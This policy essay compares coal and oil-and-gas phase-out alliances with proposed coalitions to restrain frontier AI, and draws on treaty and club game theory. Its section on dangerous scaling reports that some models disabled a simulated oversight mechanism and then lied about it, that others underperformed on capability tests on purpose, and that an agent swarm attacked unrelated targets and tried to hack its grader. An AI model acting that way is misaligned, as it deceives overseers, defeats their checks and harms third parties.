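# Coalitions of the willing for restraining frontier AI development without global buy-in

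## What a partial coalition is, and the two cases compared

A partial coalition, or coalition of the willing, is a group of states, sometimes with companies, that binds itself to a restraint without waiting for everyone to join. Most people know the phrase from the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003, but governments have also formed coalitions to give something up together. In 2017 Canada and the United Kingdom launched the Powering Past Coal Alliance (PPCA), whose members pledge to end coal power without carbon capture. In 2021 Denmark and Costa Rica launched the Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance (BOGA), whose members pledge to end new oil and gas licensing.

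Partial coalitions now have advocates in artificial intelligence who want to restrain frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026) proposed that AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of development, separately from any deal with authoritarian governments. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the companies that such limits would bind.

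The most important difference between the two cases is how concentrated the harm can be. Each tonne of coal adds a little harm, about the same amount whoever burns it, so a group that burns less does some good even if nobody follows. In AI, one very capable unsafe model might do most of the harm by itself, so a coalition could restrain nearly every developer and still prevent little of the harm if it missed the one that builds that model.

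### Coalitions, treaties, clubs, deals and declarations

A universal treaty, such as the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change, is open to all states and aims to include them all. Its terms must suit almost every government, which limits how specific they can be. A partial coalition accepts fewer members in return for a more specific promise. It can also work inside a treaty. The founders of the coal alliance, for example, cited the Paris goals as their reason for acting.

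The coal alliance takes any government willing to make its pledge. Other small groups choose their members, and diplomats call such arrangements minilateral. For example, the United States, Japan and the Netherlands have restricted sales to China of certain AI chips and chipmaking equipment, a case mentioned in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023). They didn't need many more countries to join because they already controlled much of what China wanted to buy.

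A club is a coalition that rewards members or penalises outsiders so that joining is worthwhile. The European Union's single market is an example. A state that accepts its rules may sell to all the other members on equal terms, and loses that right if it leaves. The chip controls also penalise an outsider, China, but they are not a club in this sense because China cannot escape them by joining.

A bilateral deal has two parties. The British Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a recent example, covering computing power, defence, AI security and international governance. In a joint declaration, governments announce a common view or aim, and a signatory that does nothing afterwards breaks no specific promise. The UK-Norway statement is close to this because it is a statement of intent. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries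 and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The text is in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), and Stanciuc reported on it in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). Two months later, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) reaffirmed governments' "common responsibility" for building safe AI.

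The coal alliance blurs the line between a coalition and a declaration, since its founding text is a declaration and sets no penalty for members that fail to deliver. It still counts as a coalition because of what its members pledge. In the Powering Past Coal Alliance's *PPCA Declaration* (2017), each government commits to phase out its existing coal power that lacks carbon capture and to allow no new stations of that kind within its jurisdiction. A government can do both alone, and others can see whether it does. Likewise, promising to stop its own companies from training AI models commits a government to act, whereas calling on the world to test those models does not.

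### Why coal invites the comparison

Coal is the largest single source of carbon dioxide emissions in the world, according to the International Energy Agency's (IEA) *Coal 2025* (2025). A coal-fired power station emits twice as much carbon dioxide as a gas-fired one for the same electricity, according to the UK government's *Powering Past Coal Alliance declaration*. A country that closes its coal plants is still affected by the emissions from other countries' plants. Ho and colleagues make a parallel point about AI. A state's own regulation may fail to protect even its own territory, because people can use AI products from abroad and the effects of accidents and misuse also cross borders.

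In both cases, those who continue the activity also benefit from it. In 2026 the war between the United States and Iran disrupted shipments of oil and liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz. Countries with spare coal plants burned more coal in place of expensive gas, and the IEA forecast record world demand of 8.94 billion tonnes for the year, according to Mining Weekly's *Global coal demand forecast to rise by 1.2% in 2026* (2026). Countries that had already shut their coal plants did not have that option. In AI the benefits of continuing are larger and partly military. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that people were already using national competitiveness as an argument against regulation. According to a memo from Uppsala University (2026), mid-sized economies can either depend on foreign frontier models or limit their use of AI and risk falling irreversibly behind.

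The Powering Past Coal Alliance now has 65 national governments as members, but neither China nor India belonged when S&P Global reported on it in December 2023. The IEA puts those two countries at 71% of world coal consumption in 2024. Their share is slightly lower for coal burned to generate electricity, which is what the alliance targets. The IEA estimated that use at about 5,960 million tonnes worldwide in 2025, with China burning roughly 3,000 million and India 940 million, or about two thirds between them. Even if every other country joined the alliance and closed all its coal plants, that two thirds would remain.

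The comparison is weaker on motives. Coal does much of its damage near where it is burned. The alliance's founders cited more than 800,000 deaths a year from coal pollution and noted that wind and solar had become the cheap option in a growing number of places. A government could therefore leave coal for its own citizens' sake and gain diplomatic credit as well. A government that slows its leading AI company gives up revenue and influence in return for a lower chance of a disaster that has not yet happened. Coal coalitions may therefore have found it easier to recruit members than an AI coalition ever will.

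### How companies make a frontier model, and which ones do

A frontier model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights. The weights set the strength of the connections in a neural network, a program whose layers of simple units turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Programmers run examples through the network, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong, so no one writes the rules by hand.

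The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean enormous quantities of text, images and sound. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of these examples through a neural network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips in data centres. This stage uses the most computing power. Post-training then refines the model, partly by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, and needs a lot of skilled labour. Finally, developers connect the model to tools such as a web browser, add filters, release it and keep updating it. By early 2026, building a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

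Researchers and their algorithms are less visible than chips and data centres but matter as much, because a better algorithm gets more capability out of the same chips. Ho and colleagues cite estimates that the computing cost of reaching a fixed level of performance fell about tenfold every two years. At that rate, matching a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost $10 million in two years and $1 million in four. Developers have also improved performance after the main training run by letting a model use more computing power while it works on a problem. A developer can follow a leader cheaply through distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation spreads capabilities that frontier models already have but cannot advance the frontier.

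A coalition's simplest rule for what to restrict is a compute threshold, a number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training above which special obligations apply. The rule doesn't count the computing power a model uses after training, and it becomes less effective as algorithms improve. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), written for the World Internet Conference in China, defines frontier AI by its capabilities and sets no threshold.

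Few companies can afford the whole process. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whose AI laboratory is headquartered in London. Chinese companies are some months behind and publish the best open-weight models, which anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues' list of leading language systems from late 2025 includes models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Zhipu and Tencent in China, Mistral in France, Cohere in Canada, LG in South Korea and a Swiss public project, Apertus. These developers are far from equal. An AI coalition without the United States could not directly bind the home government of any of the three leaders, and one without China would leave out their closest competitors.

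### What dangerous scaling means

Scaling means raising a model's capability by using more computing power, data and research effort. It becomes dangerous when a single failure or misuse of the resulting model could do catastrophic harm and the developer cannot yet show that the model is safe.

Bengio and colleagues sort the harms into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society, such as lost jobs. Malicious use includes fraud, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make these weapons.

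Loss of control is a type of malfunction in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. According to Bengio and colleagues, it would require a system with the capability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that capability, and a setting that gives it enough access to do damage. Researchers have seen parts of this in the laboratory. Some models, told to reach a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests after reading that high scores would lead to restrictions.

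Bengio and colleagues judged, on evidence up to December 2025, that existing systems lacked the capabilities needed for loss of control. Amodei's case for slowing down rests largely on a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to its assignment and tried to break into the system that graded its performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was small. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months. This forecast comes from the head of Anthropic, a company with money at stake, which critics have long accused of hype and of seeking rules that suit it.

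Concern about loss of control extends beyond American companies. Qiao and colleagues, a mostly Chinese writing group with a co-lead from Cambridge, centre their category of catastrophic and existential risks on loss of control, deception and self-replication. They say researchers still poorly understand what would trigger such risks, and they rank misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as more pressing now. They write as scholars and do not speak for the Chinese government, but a coalition seeking Chinese participation would at least not have to begin by explaining the danger.

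An AI coalition would have to define what it restricts, which is harder than it was for coal negotiators. A power station either captures its carbon or does not, but experts do not yet agree on which combination or level of AI capabilities would make loss of control possible. The coalition would therefore have to set a threshold before anyone knows exactly where it should be.

### Why the one developer left out matters so much

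To illustrate how large the main difference is, suppose five countries burn coal, with one burning 40% of the total and the other four 15% each. If those four stop and nobody else burns more, 60% of the new harm is prevented.

Now suppose five developers share the world's AI training in the same proportions, and the leader has a 30% chance of building a catastrophic model over some period while each of the others has a 2% chance. If the chances are independent, the risk of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (0.70 × 0.98⁴), or about 35%. If the four followers stop, 60% of the training stops, but the risk falls only to 30%. If the leader alone stops, the risk falls to about 8%.

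The result depends on the assumption that danger is concentrated at the frontier. If each developer had the same 10% chance, the total would be 41%, falling to 19% if three of the five stopped, a proportional cut close to the one for coal. Some AI harms, such as fraud, probably grow with the number of users, much as warming grows with tonnes. The calculation also assumes that stopping is permanent. If a follower reaches the leader's level a year later, the leader's restraint has only delayed that level by a year, which helps only if somebody uses the time to make models safer. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two spent on that work could greatly reduce the risk.

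### The questions a coalition must answer

Any partial coalition, for coal or for AI, has to deal with the same five questions.

- Who joins? Sixty-five governments in the coal alliance do not make up for the absence of China and India. In AI the list of essential parties is much shorter, which makes a deal easier to write and each refusal more costly.
- Why do they stay? Every member is tempted to free-ride, which means enjoying the benefit of others' restraint without sharing its cost, and a change of government or a jump in gas prices can make the temptation stronger.
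- What moves elsewhere? Leakage is the part of a coalition's cut that disappears because the restrained activity rises somewhere else. Coal that one country leaves unburned gets cheaper for the next buyer, and chips, data centres and researchers can all relocate.
- What can others check? A coal plant is hard to hide. A training run takes place inside a data centre, and Bengio and colleagues found that outsiders know especially little about the systems that AI companies keep for internal use.
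- What can the coalition do to outsiders? Members of the coal alliance promise to restrict finance for coal power without carbon capture, which can reach projects in countries that never signed. In AI the stronger lever is a chokepoint, a step in the supply chain that few suppliers can perform, as with the equipment for making advanced chips.

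## Who joined the coal and fossil fuel alliances, and why

### How the coal alliance grew

The Powering Past Coal Alliance began on 16 November 2017 at COP23, the UN climate conference in Bonn, where 27 national and subnational governments endorsed its declaration. In 2019 cities and provinces in Australia, South Korea and the Philippines joined, along with some large utilities and investors. Another 28 members, including Chile and Singapore, joined at the 2021 conference in Glasgow, according to UNFCCC's *End of Coal in Sight at COP26*. By 2026 the alliance had 65 national governments, 52 subnational governments, and 66 businesses, financial institutions and utilities, according to its report *The global hub for coal to clean transitions*.

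Joining also became easier in September 2019, when the alliance began to admit national governments that were still working out how to phase out coal. New members mostly get public credit in return. The Government of Canada's *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (2019), an information page for companies, described membership as a way for members to draw attention to their own leadership, and offered to help each one choose a good event for announcing that it had joined.

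### What members promise

Governments pledge to close existing coal plants and allow no new ones, unless the plants capture their carbon. Large electricity users promise to run their operations without coal power that lacks carbon capture, but they can keep that promise by buying clean electricity certificates while the local grid still burns coal. Power companies promise to build no new coal plants without carbon capture and to close their old ones in time to meet the Paris goals. Investors promise to restrict finance for both existing and new plants.

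The declaration contains no binding date. Its drafters wrote only that "analysis shows" a need to end coal power by 2030 in the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and by 2040 elsewhere. Members have read this loosely. *Powering Past Coal Alliance* (Hoppe and Scheewel, 2026), a review for the NewClimate Institute, lists Germany, Slovenia, the Czech Republic and Croatia as members that set their own targets.

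The promises also cover only electricity, not coal mining, coal exports or the coal that steelmakers burn, so Colombia could join while remaining a large coal exporter. Nobody inspects the members. The Government of Canada said that the alliance would set no legal requirements and that members would do their own checking.

### Who the early members were

The most careful study of the early membership is *Prospects for powering past coal* (Jewell, Vinichenko and colleagues, 2019). The alliance then had 30 national and 22 subnational members, which together held 4.4% of the world's coal power capacity. Half of the 52 members had no coal power to give up, because 24 had no coal plants and Belgium and Scotland had already closed theirs in 2016.

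To estimate how far the other half's promises brought closures forward, the researchers compared how old plants would be at the promised closing date with the age at which plants in that country normally close. British plants averaged 47 years old in 2019 and would average 53 by the promised date of 2025. Since 2000, they had closed at 44 on average, so the promise brought few closures forward. The Netherlands was the clear exception. Its plants averaged only 10 years old, because three had opened in 2015, and the Dutch promise would close them at about 21, when the usual age was 36.

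The promised early closures of coal plants would avoid 1.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2019 and 2050. More than 70% of that would come from Italy, the Netherlands, Israel and Canada. The world's existing coal plants would emit about 242 billion tonnes if they ran for a normal lifetime, roughly 150 times the amount avoided.

The estimate of 1.6 billion tonnes depends heavily on how long plants would otherwise have run. It ranges from 0.1 to 4.5 billion tonnes for lifetimes of 20 to 60 years, and even the top of that range is under 2% of what existing plants would emit. The researchers also assumed that clean power would replace the coal. If gas replaced it, the saving would halve. Several members had planned to leave coal before the alliance existed, so the alliance's additionality, meaning the part of a promised change that would not have happened without the promise, was probably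 smaller still.

Jewell and colleagues then compared members with other countries that burn coal. Members got less of their electricity from coal, mined less of it and imported more of what they burned, so giving up coal threatened fewer mining jobs. They were also richer, and their governments scored higher on a Freedom House index of how well government functions, which covers transparency, checks on corruption and freedom from undue influence. Members differed most from the large Asian coal users in the age of their plants and the growth in demand.

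| | Alliance members | China | India | Indonesia | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of world coal power capacity | 4.4% | 46% | 11% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| Median age of coal plants (years) | 33 | 12 | 14 | 12 | 8 |
| Growth in electricity demand, 2006–2016 | 1.5% | 116% | 90% | 87% | 171% |

A government with old plants and flat demand can close the plants as they wear out. In 2019 Vietnam would have had to scrap nearly new plants while meeting power demand that had nearly tripled in ten years.

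Many of these characteristics go together, so the researchers used logistic regression to estimate how each one changes the odds of membership while holding the others fixed. They tested 11 characteristics across 69 countries, and the simplest model that fitted well needed only two, coal's share of electricity and the quality of government. Contrary to expectation, people in member countries breathed cleaner air than people elsewhere. The founders had emphasized deaths from coal smoke, but the wish to prevent them at home does not seem to explain who joined. Jewell and colleagues concluded that an affordable "entrance fee" may matter more to a government than the benefits of membership.

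Their model also gave only five of the 18 largest coal users a better than 5% chance of joining: Spain, Germany, Japan, the United States and Australia. Hoppe and Scheewel now count Spain, Germany and the United States as members. A low cost of leaving coal makes joining possible but does not guarantee it. Japan has stayed out, although its coal share and quality of government were almost identical to those of the Netherlands and it imported all its coal. It had dropped its plans to leave coal after the Fukushima accident in 2011 led it to cut back its nuclear targets.

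Blondeel, Van de Graaf and Haesebrouck (2020), in *Moving beyond coal*, reached a similar result with a different method. They studied 38 countries using qualitative comparative analysis, in which researchers code each condition as present or absent and look for combinations that nearly always go with the outcome. Countries joined if they had a coal phase-out plan and either a record as a climate leader or no strong coal industry. They stayed out if they had a strong coal industry, or if they had neither a plan nor a record of climate leadership.

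Both routes into the alliance include a phase-out plan, but this is less informative than it looks because such a plan is nearly the same as the promise members make. It does suggest that many early members had decided to leave coal before they joined.

### South Korea and other recent joiners

South Korea, which joined the Powering Past Coal Alliance on 17 November 2025 at the climate conference in Belém, is the best example of a large coal user signing up. It has the seventh-largest coal fleet in the world, according to the Powering Past Coal Alliance (2025), and was not among the five large users identified as plausible members in the 2019 model. The government promised to build no new coal plants without carbon capture and to close 40 of its 61 existing plants by 2040, according to Japan Beyond Coal's *S.Korea joins the “PPCA” signaling its commitment to phase out coal*. It set no closing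 date for the other 21, as The Star's *Seoul moves towards coal exit* (2025) also noted.

The alliance therefore admitted South Korea, an OECD country, on terms well short of the 2030 date in the alliance's declaration. South Korea also fits the pattern in that it is rich, imports nearly all its coal, and had already reduced coal's share of its electricity from 42.5% in 2015 to 30.5% in 2024. Joining confirmed an existing decline, though the ban on new plants and the 40 closures are far more specific than anything Japan has promised.

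The Powering Past Coal Alliance announced two other new members at Belém. Guatemala promised to end coal power before 2040. Bahrain had never had any coal power, as the alliance acknowledged, but it adds as much to a count of member governments as South Korea does.

### The oil and gas alliance

The Beyond Oil and Gas Alliance began at the Glasgow conference in November 2021, with stricter rules than the coal alliance's. Its core members promise to end new licensing and to set a date, in line with the Paris Agreement, for ending oil and gas production. Associate members have taken some steps in that direction, and "friends" support the aim. The eight founding core members were Costa Rica, Denmark, France, Greenland, Ireland, Quebec, Sweden and Wales, according to IISD, the research institute that hosts the secretariat. California, Portugal and New Zealand joined as associates and Italy as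 a friend.

Few of these governments had much oil or gas production to give up. Costa Rica, Greenland and Sweden produced practically none. Denmark was a significant producer, but the year before the launch it had banned new North Sea exploration and promised to end production by 2050, as Offshore Engineer's *'Beyond Oil' Alliance Lands Members, but No Support from Large Oil Producers* recounted. Britain, which hosted the conference and still had a large North Sea industry, did not join.

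The Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance has grown slowly, and few producers will make the demanding promise it requires. A year later, at the next UN conference, it signed up only Fiji and Chile as friends and still had no large producer, according to AFP's *Alliance to phase out hydrocarbons struggles to attract members* (2022). It has been firmer about its terms than the coal alliance, which has accepted weaker promises and gained 65 national governments. When New Zealand's new government moved to repeal the exploration ban on which its membership rested, the Beyond Oil & Gas Alliance warned that repeal would end the membership, and New Zealand left in June 2025.

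### Santa Marta and the proposed treaty

At the 2025 UN climate conference in Belém, about 80 countries wanted the final text to mention a "roadmap" away from fossil fuels. These conferences decide by consensus, and the attempt failed. Colombia and the Netherlands responded by calling a separate conference in Santa Marta, Colombia, for 24 to 29 April 2026.

According to *Santa Marta* (Dunne, 2026), published by Carbon Brief, the hosts chose not to invite China, Russia or the United States, and apparently left out India too. Colombia's environment minister, Irene Vélez Torres, suggested that the excluded countries had not shown the spirit needed for a "coalition of the willing". Panama's climate envoy agreed, saying the meeting would otherwise have repeated the UN talks. The British envoy thought China should feel welcome, and one experienced observer wondered why Indonesia was missing when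 it was already working with richer countries on its energy transition.

Fifty-seven countries, counting the EU and the Vatican, took part in the first conference on transitioning away from fossil fuels, hosted by Colombia and the Netherlands. Colombian officials said the participants accounted for a third of the world's economy and oil consumption but only a fifth of its oil production (Parolin, 2026, *Colombia gets ball rolling on fossil fuel shift talks*, Argus). The participants made no new commitments to phase out fossil fuels, and the hosts wrote that new targets had not been the aim (*Co-host takeaways on the first conference on transitioning away from fossil fuels*, 2026). The hosts announced a second conference in 2027, which Tuvalu and Ireland will host, and three voluntary work programmes on national roadmaps, finance, and trade between producers and consumers. Participants valued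 the chance to talk without negotiating, which was most of what the hosts had offered them.

By November, Colombia, the country most associated with the idea, had withdrawn from the coalition, according to PBS News' *Coalition to move away from fossil fuels presses ahead without Colombia* (2026). The other members still planned to present national roadmaps at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. The conference ended without an overarching agreement after the EU and others rejected a draft that left out fossil fuels, according to Inter Press Service's *COP31 Cover Deal Collapses as EU and Others Reject Draft* (2026).

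The separate Fossil Fuel Treaty campaign wants a binding treaty to stop the expansion of coal, oil and gas, manage the decline of existing production and pay for poorer countries to take part. Eighteen countries supported it at the time of the Santa Marta conference, though the hosts left it out of the conference's results. By 18 November, 30 countries did, most recently Kenya, Ghana, Panama, Guatemala, Nepal and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fosil yakıt kullanımını sonlandırmak için uluslararası girişime katılan ülke sayısı 30'a çıktı*. Supporters have agreed to develop a treaty but have no binding obligations yet. In *COP31 deadlock on fossil fuels and finance*, the campaign described its supporters as countries of the Global South and accused European governments of presenting roadmaps with almost no new policy. Many supporters produce little fuel and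 would gain from the treaty's finance. Their commitment will be tested when a treaty text requires a producer such as Ghana to stop issuing licences.

### The selection problem

The first governments to join each of these groups were those with little to lose by joining. This selection problem makes a coalition look more effective than it is in two ways. First, the number of members overstates how much of the activity the coalition covers. Second, if members do better than outsiders, part of the gap comes from differences that existed before they joined.

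An invented example illustrates the first effect. Five countries burn 0, 2, 3, 25 and 70 units of coal. Leaving coal would cost them 0, 1, 2, 10 and 40 respectively, and the public credit for joining an alliance is worth 3 to each. The first three join because the credit is worth more than leaving coal would cost them, so the alliance has 60% of the countries but 5% of the coal. The real share is also small. Hoppe and Scheewel put the 65 member countries' share of the world's coal power at 11% in 2025.

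An AI coalition would also attract the governments with the least to lose. A government whose companies train no frontier models gives up almost nothing by promising to limit such training, unless those companies supply something frontier developers need, such as chipmaking equipment. The United States and China would give up the most, so a coalition of governments with little to lose could have many members but none with a leading developer.

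### Whether early members bring in others

Supporters of these alliances reply that the first members matter less for their own emissions than for their influence on other countries' decisions. They can make alternatives to coal cheaper, make continued coal use less respectable, and give newcomers money and advice. In the invented example, suppose cheaper wind and solar halve every country's cost and a fund pays each joiner 3. The fourth country's cost falls from 10 to 2, less than the credit it would gain, so it joins and coverage rises from 5% to 30%. The fifth country's cost is still 17, so it stays out.

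There is little evidence for the first part of the reply, that the alliance lowered costs. Wind and solar became much cheaper, but the founders were already citing this in 2017, before the alliance had done anything. AI has no obvious counterpart to cheap solar power. A government that gives up a coal plant can buy the same electricity from another source, but one that holds back a more capable model can't buy an equally useful replacement. The nearest equivalent would be better safety methods, which would let developers go ahead with less risk. Early members could fund research on those.

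Hoppe and Scheewel judge that the alliance played a significant role in making it normal for countries to set end dates for coal. That is plausible, but the alliance's effect is hard to separate from other developments at the time. At Glasgow in 2021, 20 countries, including Vietnam, Morocco and Poland, promised to build no new coal plants. The UNFCCC noted then that the number of planned plants had fallen by 76% in the six years since the Paris Agreement, which came two years before the alliance.

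The best evidence on direct help comes from Morocco. When it joined in 2023, it got more than 60% of its electricity from coal and had no formal date for ending coal power. Two years later it promised to do so by 2040 if it received enough international support, or during the 2040s without it. Experts whom Hoppe and Scheewel cite attribute the date directly to membership. Morocco had already promised in 2021 to build no new coal plants, and the 2040 date depends on other countries' money, but its promise became firmer after it joined.

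Germany, by contrast, had about as much coal capacity as all the existing members combined when it joined in 2019, so its arrival looked like a breakthrough. A national commission had already proposed phasing out coal by 2038, with €40 billion in aid for the affected regions, and parliament wrote that deadline into law in 2020. Hoppe and Scheewel found that membership did not speed up the phase-out, though German policymakers said that joining sent a strong signal abroad.

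Hoppe and Scheewel also report that members have on average cut coal's share of their electricity faster than non-members. The selection problem is most serious here, because governments with ageing plants and flat demand would probably have cut faster anyway. Nine years after the alliance began, neither China nor India has a plan to phase out coal. The alliance has at least begun working with countries that have not joined. Since 2023 it has hosted the Coal Transition Commission, which Indonesia and France chair together. The commission advises on how to close plants and pay for the closures. Bi, Bauer and Jewell have modelled whether this kind of alliance can keep growing by itself until it meets the Paris goals.

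## Free-riding and agreements that enforce themselves

No world government can make a country join a treaty or keep to one it has signed, so a coalition whose members give up something valuable has to hold together through the members' own interests. Economists call an agreement self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, Barrett (1994) concluded that such agreements do little better than no agreement at all.

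### How large a coalition can hold together

In the simplest version of the theory, each of N identical countries either cuts its pollution or does not. Cutting costs a country c and gives every country, itself included, a benefit b. The theory assumes that b < c, so no country gains by cutting alone, and that c < Nb, so the world as a whole gains from every cut.

Some countries then form a coalition and do what is best for its members as a group. With k members, each member's cut brings the group a benefit of kb and costs c, so the members cut only if kb ≥ c. The size of the stable coalition is the smallest whole number k that meets this condition.

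Suppose N = 20, b = 3 and c = 10. In a coalition of three, each cut would bring the members a total of 9 and cost 10, so none of them cuts. In a coalition of four, each cut brings the members a total of 12, so all four cut. Each member then gets 12 − 10 = 2, while each of the 16 outsiders gets 12 without cutting.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that leaves would get |
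|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 15 | 12 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 27 |
| 20 | 50 | no outsiders | 57 |

None of the four members leaves, because if one did, the other three would stop cutting and it would lose its 2. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements*, which applies the theory to infectious disease, calls this a carrot and a stick, because the coalition does more when a country joins and less when one leaves.

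A fifth member would leave. With five members each gets 5, but if one drops out, the other four still find cutting worthwhile, so the leaver gets 12. Members of any larger coalition have the same incentive to leave. If all 20 countries cut, each would get 50, but any one of them could get 57 by leaving.

The four cuts produce a total gain of 200 out of a possible 1,000. Adding more countries doesn't enlarge the coalition, because N does not appear in the condition kb ≥ c. A larger benefit shrinks the coalition. If b rises to 6, two countries are enough to make cutting worthwhile, so the stable coalition has two members and captures only a tenth of the possible gain. If b falls to 1, the coalition has ten members and captures half of the possible gain, but the possible gain is much smaller.

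Barrett also modelled countries that deal with one another repeatedly, which lets them punish a free-rider by cutting emissions less in future. But this hurts the punishers too, so they would rather forgive and start again. Barrett therefore counted only threats that the other members would not want to renegotiate away once someone had cheated, and the result was almost as discouraging.

The coal alliance's 65 national governments don't contradict the theory, which is about cuts that cost a country more than it gets back, because most of the early members gave up little. Their promises also don't depend on one another, so Britain would not reopen its coal plants if Canada left. The alliance lasts because membership requires little sacrifice, and the theory gives no reason to expect it to spread to countries for which leaving coal is expensive.

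Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, distinguishes compliance (keeping a promise) from participation (making one). Countries have an excellent record of complying with treaties, but this is partly because those unwilling to do what a treaty requires never sign it. Barrett thinks deterring free-riders is the hardest problem for negotiators. He argues that the negotiators of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases focused on targets and timetables and neglected this problem.

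### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) proposed a club of countries that would make it costly to stay out. Each member would set a carbon price, a charge on every ton of carbon dioxide emitted, at or above an agreed minimum. Members would also put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members.

In the 20-country example, suppose that members must cut and that each member's tariff costs each outsider 1. Joining costs a country 10 and returns 3 from its own cut, a net cost of 7, but it also saves the country 1 for every existing member. A country therefore gains by joining once more than seven others belong, and when all 20 have joined, each gets 50 and nobody pays a tariff. With fewer than seven others, a member gains by leaving, so the club falls apart.

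Nordhaus tested the idea in a model that divides the world into 15 regions, using estimates of their emissions, their trade and what it would cost them to cut emissions. Each region joins only if it gains. He tried four carbon prices, each with tariffs from 0 to 10%. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four prices.

| Agreed carbon price per ton | Emissions cut if every region joins | What it takes |
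|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | A tariff of about 2% brings in every region |
| $25 | 18% | A tariff of about 2% brings in every region |
| $50 | 36% | A tariff of 5% captures over 90% of the possible gains |
| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff does not bring in every region |

For example, if the other rich countries form a $25 club without a tariff, the United States is $8.2 billion a year better off staying out, but with a 4% tariff it is $44.1 billion a year better off joining.

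The club fails at $100 because cutting emissions gets much more expensive while the tariff hurts outsiders no more than before. A large country that counts only its own damage might choose a carbon price of $2.50 when worldwide damage is $25 a ton, and $10 when it is $100. Joining would mean raising its price by $22.50 in the first case and $90 in the second. A modest penalty can therefore produce modest restraint but not drastic restraint, which also matters for the trade penalties some people propose for AI.

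The joiners in the model resemble the members of the coal alliance. The European Union joined under 83% of the combinations of price and tariff above zero, China under 63% and India under 53%.

### Objections to the club

Nordhaus assumed that countries would first amend trade law to ban retaliation. Barrett and Dannenberg (*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, 2019) do not find such a promise credible, because countries hold back from tariffs only when they expect others to do the same. Retaliation makes a club harder to start. If every outsider in the 20-country example answers with a tariff that costs each member 1, a country gains from joining only once more than 13 others belong, instead of more than seven.

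Trade law is an obstacle even if no country retaliates. A tariff on all of a country's exports, whatever their carbon content, conflicts with existing treaties, and Nordhaus warned that the damage to the trading system might outweigh the benefit. A tariff based on the carbon in each product, like the European Union's carbon border charge, targets emissions more directly but puts little pressure on countries to join. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of its electricity, so such a charge would barely affect its coal plants.

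It is also unclear who would set the price and the tariff. When Nordhaus set worldwide damage at $25 a ton, the best price was $9 for South Africa, $14 for China, $28 for the United States and $38 for the European Union. He left open where negotiations would settle and who would start them. Bourany (2024), who studies how a club should allow for differences between rich and poor countries, still considers trade sanctions necessary to get countries to join.

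Barrett and Dannenberg tested linked agreements on students in groups of five. Each player chose whether to contribute to a common good, and contributing cost the player more than it returned to them. The group could also vote to make cooperation on trade depend on contributing, with retaliation allowed. The researchers ran 20 groups under each set of rules.

When trade mattered a lot, players gained by contributing once three of the five did so. If a single vote was enough to link the issues, 19 groups tried linking them, of which 15 cooperated well and four failed. When trade mattered less, four contributors were needed, and although all 20 groups tried linking, fewer than half succeeded. Results improved when the link took effect only if enough players voted for it, and those who did then had to contribute. Under these rules, three quarters of the groups linked the issues and cooperated,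 even when trade mattered less.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, used this design. It banned trade in ozone-destroying chemicals between members and outsiders, and took effect only after enough countries had joined. Kyoto had no trade penalty and set limits only for rich countries. Barrett attributes the treaties' different outcomes to these incentives. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, thinks this explanation is incomplete because the ozone chemicals had cheap substitutes and fossil fuels did not. Nordhaus's results at $25 and $100 support the same point. The trade ban probably helped a great deal, but it had to overcome only a small cost.

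### When everyone fears the same catastrophe

So far, each cut has done the same small amount of good. Cooperation is easier when countries know how bad a catastrophe would be and how many of them must cut to prevent it. In the 20-country example, suppose every country loses 30 unless at least 16 of them cut. If 15 others are already cutting, the next country loses a net 7 by cutting but avoids the loss of 30. It therefore cuts out of self-interest, and none of the 16 then wants to stop. They must trust one another, though, because a country that expects only ten others to cut has no reason to do so itself.

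Now suppose nobody knows how many cuts are needed to prevent catastrophe, and every number from 1 to 20 is equally likely. One more cut lowers the chance of catastrophe by 5 percentage points, which is worth 1.5 to the country that makes it. The cut still costs that country 7, so nobody cuts. If only four numbers are possible, one cut is worth 7.5 and cooperation can return, but with five it is worth only 6 and cooperation fails.

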